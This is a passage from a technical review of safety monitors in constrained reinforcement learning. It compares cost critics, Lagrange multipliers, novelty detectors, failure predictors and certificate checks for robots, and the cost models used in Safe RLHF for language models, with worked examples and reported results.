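If a more reckless policy replaces the one used in training, a cost critic still predicts future costs as if the old policy will act after the current step. Similarly, training pushed a multiplier network's output λ(s) to zero in states where the old policy was well within its limit, and it stays at zero there under the new policy.

The new policy may even result from using the critic to choose actions. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone whose planner had no information about the obstacles in a room. They trained a safety critic, similar to that of Thananjeyan and colleagues, on recorded flights, 25 of which had ended in a crash. When the predicted risk exceeded 0.1, the program searched for the actions with the lowest predicted risk.

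Predicted risk stayed low, but the drone still collided in 25 of 50 flights (50%), compared with 52% without the critic. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the search found actions unlike any in the data and that the critic underestimated their risk. This would be an extreme case of the bias that arises from choosing the lowest of several estimates. They note that the original method used several hundred failures and kept improving the critic as the robot practised, so the result doesn't show that such critics always fail.

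Their own alarm, which marks a region of states similar to past crashes, had a similar problem. When they made the planner treat this region as an obstacle, collisions fell only to 32%. The planner avoided every state that would have set off the alarm, so the remaining crashes happened outside the region, mostly near the obstacles' corners.

Another version did not intervene until the planned path entered the marked region, then steered towards a recorded safe flight. This reduced collisions to 14%. The alarm's calibration still applied because this version changed nothing before the first alarm.

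### Unseen regions and imagined futures

The most detailed evidence on unfamiliar states comes from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), which introduces a method called UNISafe. Its signal is a safety value function. Like the one Yu, Ma and colleagues used, it reflects the worst moment ahead, but on the assumption that the robot acts as safely as it can. The function is closely related to a cost critic, but Lagrangian training does not produce it.

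Seo and colleagues train it inside a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a compact state $z$ and predicts how each action changes that state. A margin $\ell(z)$ is negative in states that the model recognises as failures. Apart from discounting, the value function satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. This calculation is known as reachability analysis.

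A world model's imagined futures can leave out failures that are missing from its training data. In one example, a simulated car must stay out of two regions, but the training data never show it entering one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into that region, the next predicted image shows the car back in a safe place. The failure disappears because the model tends to produce scenes like those it was trained on.

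Suppose the true margins along a path are 0.5, 0.2 and −1, where the last is a crash. The path's value is the smallest margin, so it should be −1. If the model replaces the crash with a safe scene whose margin is 0.6, the value becomes 0.2 and the path looks safe. Checking whether the predicted scene is familiar wouldn't reveal the error, because the safe scene is familiar. The check has to cover the transition, meaning the current state and action together.

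UNISafe does this by training several networks to predict the next state and measuring how much they disagree. The aim is to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from randomness in the world. If network $k$ predicts a probability distribution $f_k$, the measure is

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k),$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same wide spread of outcomes, $u$ is zero. If they predict five equally narrow and completely separate outcomes, $u$ is $\log 5$, or about 1.6.

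The method then treats high uncertainty as a failure by replacing the margin with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $\kappa=1$ and a threshold of $\epsilon=0.5$, an uncertainty of 1.6 gives a margin of −1.1. In the example, the imagined path therefore has a negative value even though the predicted scene looks safe. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories, which limits false alarms but not misses.

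### The vehicle and block tests

Seo and colleagues compared $V$ with the exact answer for a simple simulated vehicle that had to avoid a circular obstacle. The data were 1,000 expert drives that stayed clear of danger and 50 random ones. The value function alone classified 30% of unsafe states as safe. Adding uncertainty cut this to 5% and raised the share of safe drives from 63% to 82% across 181 difficult starting positions facing the obstacle.

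UNISafe's advantage over the value function alone depended on how well the data covered failures. With no random drives in the data, the value function alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) of 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe had 0.84. With 500 random drives, both had 0.97.

In this test, the vehicle could safely leave the mapped area, but everything outside it was unfamiliar, so the uncertainty penalty would have applied to successful escapes. Seo and colleagues used the vehicle's true position to switch off the penalty there, which would be hard to do on a real robot.

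In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. A safety filter replaced actions it classified as unsafe. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs with no filter, 30% when the filter used the value function alone, and 20% when it also used epistemic uncertainty. Adding uncertainty, however, raised interventions from 7.2% to 37.7% of actions and incomplete runs from 1% to 8%.

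UNISafe intervened five times as often, which could partly explain its lower failure rate. But frequent intervention alone doesn't explain it, since a filter with a deliberately pessimistic value function intervened on 55% of actions and the arm still failed in 41% of runs. A version of UNISafe that didn't separate lack of data from randomness failed slightly less often than the full version, in 18% of runs, but left 28% incomplete.

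Seo and colleagues also changed the blocks' size, weight and friction, and tested a second task policy that hadn't generated the training data. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

| Condition | No filter | Value function alone | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, original blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Original policy, altered blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| New policy, original blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% |
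| New policy, altered blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% |

The value function alone helped under familiar conditions, made little difference with altered blocks, and did worse than no filter with the new policy. $V$ assumes the safest possible actions, so in theory a change of task policy shouldn't matter. But the new policy can bring the arm into states that the data cover poorly, where both the alarm and the fallback action are unreliable. UNISafe reduced failures in all four conditions, but incomplete runs rose from 4% to 28% with the new policy and original blocks.

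The last test used a real robot arm and a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, now with a filter. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the value function alone and in 8% with UNISafe, even though they had given the value function a stricter threshold to make the comparison fairer. Because every recording was a failure, the replays can't measure how often either filter would interrupt a safe move.

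UNISafe can also stop the robot if even the fallback action is too uncertain. In demonstrations with the Jenga tower, a change in the target block's colour didn't trigger a stop, but much larger changes to the scene did. Stopping is a sensible response to an unfamiliar image, but a few examples don't establish how reliable it is. Seo and colleagues add that the model's prediction can be wrong even when a transition is familiar.

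### A failure mode missing from the data

Feldman and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the data omit one kind of failure. Their alarm uses recorded or simulated flights that a person watches and stops if they become unsafe, rather than a critic or a multiplier. It compares each new state with the nearest state at which a flight was stopped and with the nearest safe state. A conformal threshold limits misses to a chosen rate, 5% in this experiment.

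The drone could hit pillars in the upper or lower half of a room, depending mainly on where it started. Feldman and colleagues built three alarms, each from 25 crashes. The share of flights that started in the upper half was zero for the first alarm, 25% for the second, and 50% for the third. The researchers then varied this share in the test.

The miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix of crashes in the test, as long as the data included both kinds. With data from lower starts only, it rose steadily as upper starts became more common in the test. An alarm's miss rate can therefore stay steady when the frequency of known failures changes, provided the data includes examples of each.

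They also derive a limit on the damage. With $N$ recorded crashes and a target miss rate of $\varepsilon$, the miss rate after a shift is at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2q-q^2),$$

where $q$ measures how much the distribution of failures has changed. If the only change is the arrival of a new kind of failure, $q$ is at most its share of all failures. With 25 crashes, a 5% target and a new kind that makes up 10% of failures, the limit is about 23%. To use this formula, an operator has to know how common the new failure will be, which is rarely possible before it happens.

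A critic trained on the same flights would have the same gap. Its cost estimate near the upper pillars would be an extrapolation, and if that estimate were too low, the monitor would miss those crashes without any sign of trouble. Gao and colleagues found that critics tend to underestimate costs even on the tasks they were trained on.

### Harms that never counted as a cost

When the cost signal omits a harm, a critic can be accurate and still give no warning. Suppose a warehouse robot often parks in front of a fire exit, but its cost signal counts only collisions. An accurate critic will predict a cost close to zero for parking there, and the correct multiplier will also be close to zero. More data or more critics won't help. A measure of unfamiliarity won't help either, because the robot has parked there hundreds of times.

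Once someone notices the harm, the critic has to learn a new cost. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, point out that existing constrained methods adapt poorly when the cost function changes. Their method separates what will happen from how costly it is. In the simplest version of this idea, the cost is a weighted sum of features of the situation, $c=\phi^{\mathsf T}w$. The network learns the discounted total $\psi$ of each future feature, and the cost forecast is

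$$Q_C(s,a)=\psi(s,a)^{\mathsf T}w.$$

For the parked robot, suppose the expected totals are 0.02 for collisions and 3 for time spent blocking an exit. If only collisions count, the weights are 1 and 0, and the forecast is 0.02. Giving blocked exits a weight of 0.1 raises the forecast to 0.32 without the robot having to drive again. This works only if the features already record whether the robot is blocking an exit. The new forecast also still describes the old policy.

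People can find some of these harms by watching the system. For their tests with a real drone, Feldman and colleagues started with a planner that already avoided obstacles. One author watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them, for example because the drone passed too close above a table or flew through a ladder. After the planner was modified using these labels, it flew higher over the table and went around the ladder in the real room. But the labels reflect only what one person could see on video and considered unsafe.

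## Comparison with anomaly and uncertainty detectors

Cost critics and multiplier networks don't indicate when a situation lies outside their training data. Some detectors are built only to flag such situations, and others learn to predict failure from recordings of past runs. Both kinds need separate training, and often separate data, so they are worth building only if they detect dangers that the by-products of constrained training miss.

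### Four kinds of situation

The table shows how a cost critic and a novelty detector should respond to a warehouse robot's situation, assuming that both work as intended.

| Situation | Example | Cost critic | Novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | An empty aisle that the robot uses daily | Silent | Silent |
| Familiar and dangerous | A blind corner where it often hit trolleys in training | Alarm | Silent |
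| Unfamiliar and dangerous | A forklift, when training had none | Unpredictable | Alarm |
| Unfamiliar and safe | A repainted floor | Unpredictable | False alarm |

The critic's output is unpredictable in the last two cases because its network has to extrapolate. The novelty detector responds to both the forklift and the new paint. No threshold reliably separates them because the detector's score measures how unusual a situation is, regardless of its consequences.

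A detector's training data determines which situations it treats as familiar. Constrained training produces many recordings of collisions, and a detector trained on all of them would treat the moments before a collision as normal. If the engineer leaves out the harmful runs, those moments become unfamiliar, and the detector can also catch known dangers as long as they look different from safe situations.

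*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of unfamiliarity: states that the agent seldom met in training, and changed dynamics, where the environment responds differently to the same actions. It argues that earlier detectors covered either unfamiliar states, by measuring uncertainty about a state's value, or changed dynamics, but not both.

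### How the detectors work

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both measure disagreement among predictions. An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same job, like the groups of cost critics described earlier, and their outputs tend to differ more where data were scarce. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by running the same input through it several times, each time with a different random selection of units switched off. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared three uncertainty methods in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that ensembles detected novelty best. But *BCPPO* cautions that disagreement among critics can also come from unstable training and does not prove an action unsafe.

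Density scores measure how common an observation was in the training data. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduce one such score, logpZO, in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* They train a network to transform observations from successful runs into noise with a standard normal distribution. The score for a new observation is the squared length of the noise vector the network produces from it. If the vector has 100 entries, familiar observations should score about 100, give or take 14, so a score of 180 would be a clear outlier.

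To get a reconstruction score, Prashant and colleagues train a network to compress each new state into a short code and rebuild it, given the previous state. The network rebuilds a state well if it often saw similar transitions in training, and badly otherwise, so a large error suggests novelty. They set their conformal threshold using familiar transitions, so it can limit false alarms but not misses, although they present it as a guarantee of detection.

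Transition-based detectors predict the result of each action and compare it with what happens. Suppose a command normally moves a robot 0.50 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. If the robot moves only 0.42 metres on a wet floor, it is four standard deviations short of the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, this deviation adds $4^2/2=8$ to the score $-\log q(s'\mid s,a)$, where $q$ is the model's probability density for the next state.

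Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments. The anomalies included corrupted observations, faulty actions and altered dynamics. Their own detector, which combines a forward prediction with a backward one, had the highest average AUC, 0.958. It took 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for a strong ensemble-based detector. The backward prediction added no measurable benefit, and they recommend the simpler forward-only version.

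At a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps, the false-alarm rate was 12.8% per step. To stay silent throughout a safe run, a monitor would need a much stricter threshold. The test also counted detected anomalies whether or not they led to harm.

A transition detector can't respond until an action has had an unexpected result. In the earlier example where rain halves a car's braking power, nothing looks wrong while the car cruises towards the obstacle. The first hard braking reveals the change, and by then the car may be too close to stop. Mittag and colleagues also point out that such detectors miss an agent that has entered unfamiliar states where every step is still predictable.

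They also found a flaw in the usual way of testing. Many scores drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so a difference between scores before and after a fault can be due to drift. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect faults in runs that had none. In an earlier study led by Mittag, one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the comparison used the same moments in matching fault-free runs. A test of a cost critic could have the same flaw, for example if the critic's output always rises towards the end of a delivery.

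### A critic that reports its own uncertainty

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a plain safety critic with uncertainty-based alternatives. Its critic predicts the discounted probability of a safety violation, much like those of Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues, and also estimates how well the data support each prediction. A recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over from the task policy when either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold.

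The critic is "evidential", which means that one pass through the network produces both the prediction and its uncertainty. For each state and action it outputs four numbers. The first, $m$, gives the predicted risk after conversion to a probability. The other three give the epistemic uncertainty,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\nu$ is the strength of the evidence for $m$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the noise in the training targets. With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$, strong evidence ($\nu=10$) gives an uncertainty of 0.05 and weak evidence ($\nu=0.5$) gives 1. Training penalises the network for combining strong evidence with a wrong prediction.

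In the three tasks, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, another had to carry a nut to a peg, and a physical arm had to plug in a USB connector without touching parts of a motherboard. Shithil and Liu set the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task. They then tested the critics in familiar conditions and after changes such as new distractor objects or a different cable layout. The table shows balanced accuracy over safe and unsafe runs, where 0.5 is chance.

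| Task and conditions | Plain critic | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential, risk only | Evidential, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, familiar | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Blocks, shifted | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Nut, familiar | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Nut, shifted | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| USB, familiar | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
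| USB, shifted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The plain critic did well only on the blocks task in familiar conditions. Changed conditions reduced every method's accuracy, and the full evidential critic lost about 10 points on each task. On the USB task in changed conditions, it correctly left 91% of safe runs unflagged but missed 43% of the unsafe ones.

Without its uncertainty threshold, the evidential critic did no better than the plain one, so its more elaborate training did not improve the risk forecast. But the table may overstate what the uncertainty signal adds. Adding a second trigger can't reduce the number of alarms, yet when Shithil and Liu added the uncertainty threshold on the shifted USB task, the share of safe runs that triggered no alarm rose from 64% to 91%. The two versions must therefore have differed in something else, most likely the risk threshold, which the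 paper doesn't give for the risk-only version.

The full evidential critic also gave earlier warnings. On average, it raised a warning 29% of the way through a run with the blocks and 26% of the way through the USB task, compared with 37% and 28% for the plain critic and 53% and 37% for the ensemble. It took 1.0 milliseconds per decision in simulation and 2.6 on the physical robot, about the same as the plain critic, while the ensemble took 7.0 and 8.2. The difference mattered little here because the simulated block arm chose a new action every 20 milliseconds and the physical robot every 100.

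On the USB task, the evidential critic had a calibration error of 0.07 in familiar conditions and 0.09 in shifted ones, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 for the ensemble. The paper presents these errors as measures of the uncertainty estimate and doesn't specify which event the probabilities forecast, so the errors don't show that a stated risk of 30% means harm in 30% of cases.

Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events while the task policy was learning. On the physical robot, a three-hour session averaged 56 unsafe events without a recovery policy, 35 when the plain critic triggered recovery, and 15 with the full method. The full method also had 30% fewer unsafe events than the plain critic with the blocks and 13% fewer with the nut. It had the highest final success rate on all three tasks.

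All the critics in the prediction table were trained on data collected and labelled for predicting violations. Their results give little direct evidence about a cost critic left over from Lagrangian training, which is trained with a different policy, on different data and often on a cost that keeps accumulating after the first violation. But if a critic built for prediction falls from 0.85 to 0.66 when the scene changes, there is no obvious reason to expect a leftover critic to do better.

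### Detectors trained on successful runs

Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, needs no recordings of failures. It suits robots that learn by imitating people, because their training data consist of successful demonstrations, so failures are almost bound to be unfamiliar. The method computes a novelty score at each step and compares it with a conformal threshold that varies over the run.

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Some were density scores, and another was based on distance to clusters of past observations. For another, they trained one network to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network on successful data, and treated a failure to copy as a sign of novelty. They also tested STAC, an existing method that samples 256 possible plans at each step and measures how much they differ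 from the previous step's plans for the same moments.

The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. These averages use the best score in each setting, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance, so a single score would do somewhat worse. The density score logpZO was the most consistent and took about 0.04 seconds per step. STAC took 1.45 seconds, too slow to run on the physical robot.

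The physical tests also exposed such detectors to harmless novelty. In one, the towel started crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it. In another, the robot had to wipe up the spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, most scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. Thresholds set using successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but an operator can collect such runs only after the robot has been working in those conditions for a while.

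Scores can also fail because of how the robot's policy works. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) found no existing detector that did well in every setting it tested. STAC did best in two settings but scored only 0.06 in another, where the robot carried out each plan completely before making a new one. Successive plans never covered the same moment, so STAC had nothing to compare.

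### Failure predictors under shift

When recordings of failures are available, an engineer can train a network to predict failure directly. SAFE does this for robots that follow written instructions. It reads the internal activity of the robot's policy network and outputs a failure score at every step. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAFE more robust by adding runs with distractor objects, reworded instructions or both. They added these runs to SAFE's training data, to the data used to set the threshold on its score, or to both.

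F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the average F1 over a wide range of thresholds for two policies in simulation and two on a physical robot, all under changed conditions. It also gives the F1 of an alarm that sounds on every run.

| Policy | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
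| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, physical | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, physical | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The extra runs helped in every case. For the physical π0 robot, however, both methods scored below the constant alarm at every threshold tested. The constant alarm's score implies that about 58% of that robot's runs failed. A constant alarm is no substitute for a monitor, since its F1 would be 0.02 if only 1% of runs failed. But scoring below it when failures are this common means that the detectors missed many of them.

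Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an AUC, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on the same robot. Both values cover only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reached, so a value below 0.5 is not necessarily worse than chance. A random alarm whose thresholds reached a false-alarm rate of 90% would get $0.9^2/2\approx0.41$. A method can raise its AUC just by reaching higher false-alarm rates, so F1 is the safer comparison here.

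Moving from simulation to a physical robot can itself be a large shift. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), every monitor had an AUC of 1.00 on one set of simulated tasks. The best monitor on the physical robot had an AUC of 0.84 (uncertainty range 0.64 to 1.00) and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs.

### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that tests a dedicated detector against a cost critic from constrained training on the same task, though several come close.

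Shithil and Liu trained a policy with constraint penalties on all three of their tasks. On the USB task, it averaged 37 unsafe events per session, compared with 49 for the same algorithm without penalties. They evaluated only the policy's behaviour. If the policy produced cost estimates, they could have added them to the prediction table as another column.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) reuses a critic from Lagrangian training to control a local electricity grid. The critic predicts reward minus λ times cost, and dropout or an ensemble produces several predictions for each input. When these disagree too much, a conventional optimiser takes over from the learned policy. The disagreement serves as a novelty detector, but the alarm uses only this signal and ignores the predicted value itself. Because the critic combines reward and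 cost into one number, it also can't show whether the disagreement concerns money or overloaded lines.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* provides the best evidence that cost critics from constrained training can still be useful after a shift. The method trains its critics during constrained pretraining and freezes them in deployment, where they reduce the probability of actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. Compared with the same kind of agent without this check, agents with it had lower or equal average cost on all five benchmarks and higher reward on four, after a short period of adaptation. This comparison doesn't show whether a novelty detector would have done as well, and the paper gives no alarm rates.

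An engineer could also feed the by-products of safety-constrained training into a dedicated failure predictor. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian and Abdellatif, 2023) did this with the reward critic of an ordinary agent. It groups similar states using the critic's values and learns which patterns precede a violation. It predicted violations accurately about halfway through a run, with few false alarms, even though the critic had not been trained on safety. Cost critics and state-wise multipliers might make better inputs, and comparing predictors with and without them would show whether they add information.

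### Combining alarms

A critic for familiar danger and a detector for unfamiliar danger seem natural partners, but using both changes the false-alarm rate. If each raises a false alarm in 10% of safe runs, and they do so independently, the chance that at least one sounds is

$$1-0.9^2=0.19.$$

If the two alarms were independent, each would need a limit of about 5.1% to bring the pair back to 10%, since $1-0.949^2\approx0.10$. Real alarms are rarely independent, so the combined rate of two alarms with 10% limits could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. A safer procedure is to convert both scores to a common scale, such as their percentile among safe runs, take the higher one at each step, and calibrate a single conformal threshold on the result, using safe runs that were not used for the conversion.

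Stricter thresholds also catch fewer dangers. Suppose the critic alone catches 62 of 100 dangers at a 10% false-alarm rate, but only 55 at 5.1%. The novelty detector then has to catch more than seven of the other 45 for the pair to outperform the critic alone. If it catches 15, the pair detects 70 dangers. If nearly all dangers are familiar and it catches only four, the pair detects 59, and the engineer would do better with the critic alone.

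In SEVI, predicted risk and uncertainty worked better together than either did alone. The average counts for the three tasks add up to 479 unsafe events when either signal could trigger recovery, 626 when only predicted risk could, and about 695 when only uncertainty could.

A critic and novelty detector calibrated together in familiar conditions can still become useless as a pair if the novelty detector starts flagging every run, as some scores did with the green towel. The operator can limit the damage by responding differently to the two alarms. A high forecast from the critic might stop the warehouse robot, while a novelty alarm might only slow it down and send a picture to a supervisor.

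Uncertainty can also adjust the response continuously. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), an ensemble predicts the probability of staying safe over the next few steps. The lower predictions determine the safety score, and the spread across all predictions can control how strongly the system corrects the policy's actions.

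### Letting a certificate decide what is safe

All of these combinations depend on a learned score to recognise danger. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) describes a design that doesn't. Its method, CAST, samples eight plans from a diffusion policy, a robot controller that generates short action sequences from random noise and so can produce different plans for the same situation. For each plan, CAST predicts whether the robot would keep a safe distance from a known hazard during the plan and a braking manoeuvre after it, with margins for prediction errors. It discards the plans that fail this check, and a critic picks the remaining plan most likely to complete the task.

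If the errors stay within the margins, the robot stays safe during a certified plan however wrong the critic is, and a bad critic can only reduce task performance. In a simulated task of moving a can, under constraints absent from the policy's training, the original policy broke the constraint in up to 73.5% of runs. Editing its actions to make them safe reduced this to at most 2.5%, but the robot completed the task within the constraint in only 37% to 61% of runs. With CAST, the robot broke the constraint in at most 0.5% of runs and succeeded in 70% to 89%.

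When a constraint is tight, it matters whether the check comes before or after the critic's choice. In one test with a limit on effort, checking first gave a success rate of 53%, compared with 16% for letting the critic choose first and then scaling down its choice.

Raising the number of sampled plans from 8 to 32 cut success by 10 percentage points, to 77%, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a plan that the critic badly overrates. If 2% of plans are overrated this badly, a sample of 8 includes at least one of them 15% of the time, and a sample of 32 does so 48% of the time. The same selection bias makes cost critics underestimate harm, but here it reduces success without affecting safety.

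The design also produces a warning signal when no sampled plan passes the check, because the robot then has no option known to be safe. In a harder assembly task, violations occurred only in runs where the robot had to fall back on an uncertified action at least once, and the 554 runs that used only certified plans had none. However, the alarm could sound too often, since 56% of checks found no safe plan when an obstacle stood in the way of the assembly.

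Moroncelli and Roveda also train a network to predict whether safe plans will run out over the next few decisions. Its training labels come from the certificate, so training requires no recordings of harm. When an obstacle blocked one of two routes for a simulated vehicle, using these predictions raised the success rate from 81% to 95%. An engineer could use the same predictions as an early warning.

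A certificate needs a measurable hazard, a forecast of its movement and a model of the robot. It can keep the robot's hand away from a person whose position is known, but it can't protect against a harm nobody has defined. All the tests were simulations, and the safety proof assumes that hazards don't react to the robot.

### The signals side by side

The evidence column describes tests of each signal as an alarm. These tests are often much weaker than the tests of the policies that came with the signal.

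| Signal | What it detects | Known failure | Runtime cost | Evidence as an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiplier, frozen | Nothing that changes during operation | Same value in every state | None | None needed, since it cannot vary |
| Single multiplier, updated | Sustained overspending of the cost budget | Silent until costs have occurred | Negligible | Proofs about long-run averages only |
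| State-wise multiplier | States where safety sacrifices reward or is impossible | Misses rarely visited states | One network pass | Illustrations, no alarm rates |
| Solver multiplier | Conflict between the current plan and a constraint | Late measurements, fast crossing traffic | Almost none if the controller already solves the problem | 69% of avoidable collisions in a large simulated test |
| Geometric detectors | Collisions on the current course | Ignore blocked escape routes | Very low | 47% in the same test |
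| Cost critic from constrained training | Expected cost under the training policy | Underestimates cost, fails silently under shift | One network pass | Bias measured, no alarm rates |
| Critic trained for safety | Likely violations | Balanced accuracy of 0.49 to 0.66 under shift | 1 to 2.4 ms | Three tasks, one of them physical |
| The same with evidential uncertainty | Likely violations and lack of data | Missed 43% of unsafe runs on the shifted USB task | 1 to 2.6 ms | Same three tasks, unclear threshold comparison |
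| Ensembles and dropout | Lack of data | Networks can agree and be wrong | Several passes, 3 to 8 ms | Better than the plain critic in most of the same tests |
| Density scores | Observations unlike successful runs | Flag harmless novelty | About 40 ms | Four simulated and two physical tasks |
| Transition-based detectors | Faults and changed dynamics | Miss unfamiliar but predictable states | From 0.002 ms | Six simulated environments, anomalies only |
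| Failure predictors | Patterns seen before past failures | Did worse than a constant alarm on one physical robot | One small network pass | Two simulated and two physical policies |
| Certificate check | Lack of any option known to be safe | Needs a defined hazard and a good model | About 15 ms, including sampling | Simulated, no false-alarm rates |

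## Cost models and multipliers in language models

Developers can also use constrained training on language models, but the cost signal is harder to get. A simulator can detect a robot's collision, whereas people have to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Developers therefore train a separate network, the cost model, to predict those judgements.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined constrained training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a language model on people's preferences. Crowdworkers labelled each answer as safe or harmful, checking for 14 categories of harm such as violence and privacy violation. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

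The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For each pair of answers, its training loss is

$$-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)-\log\sigma(s_wC_w)-\log\sigma(s_lC_l),$$

where $w$ is the more harmful answer, $l$ is the less harmful one, $s$ is +1 for a harmful label and −1 for a safe one, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The ranking term pushes the two scores apart, while the label terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. The cost model therefore comes with a natural alarm threshold of zero.

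Fine-tuning then uses the usual constrained objective, with a budget $d$ for the average cost. The multiplier follows

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda(\bar C-d),$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost model's scores and $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.04$ and $\lambda=1$, an average cost one unit over budget raises λ to 1.04.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and called the resulting models Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

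### What remains after fine-tuning

Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The table shows when each component left over from training could warn of a harmful answer.

| Leftover | What it scores | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier λ | Nothing, since it is constant after training | Never |
| Cost model | A finished answer | After the last token |
| Cost critic | An unfinished answer | While the model is writing |

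A warning from the cost model can still prevent harm if the system holds back each answer until the check is complete, but it comes too late if the user sees each word as the model generates it.

The cost critic predicts the cost model's final score from the prompt and the text generated so far, so it could raise an alarm partway through an answer.

However, its forecast also includes something other than harm. Safe RLHF adds a small penalty for departing from an older version of the model, and charges half of it as a cost. For each token, this adds

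$$\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t)},\qquad \beta=0.1,$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the new and old models give the token. If the logarithm averages 0.2 and 200 tokens remain, the penalty adds about 2 to the forecast, ignoring discounting. This contribution shrinks to zero by the end of the answer, so the critic's output can fall steadily even when the expected harm hasn't changed. An engineer would need to correct for this before setting a threshold.

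### Two conflicting measurements of the cost model

Dai and colleagues tested their cost model on data from their own project. It classified answers as safe or harmful with 95.62% accuracy in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. A unified version, trained on data from all three rounds, reached 85.83%. The drop after the first round coincided with the addition of prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

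These figures don't separate misses from false alarms. If the unified model's miss rate and false alarm rate were equal, it would flag about 14% of safe answers. Among 1,000 answers with Beaver-v3's harm rate of 2.45%, it would catch 21 harmful answers and flag 138 safe ones, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct.

A later test gave a much worse result. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared the Safe RLHF cost model with a plain classifier, which learns only from safe and harmful labels, not from rankings. They trained the classifier on the Safe RLHF training data and tested both models on 1,000 examples from that project.

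| | Cost model | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged, out of 534 | 534 | 526 |
| Safe answers flagged, out of 466 | 422 | 22 |
| Overall accuracy | 57.8% | 97.0% |

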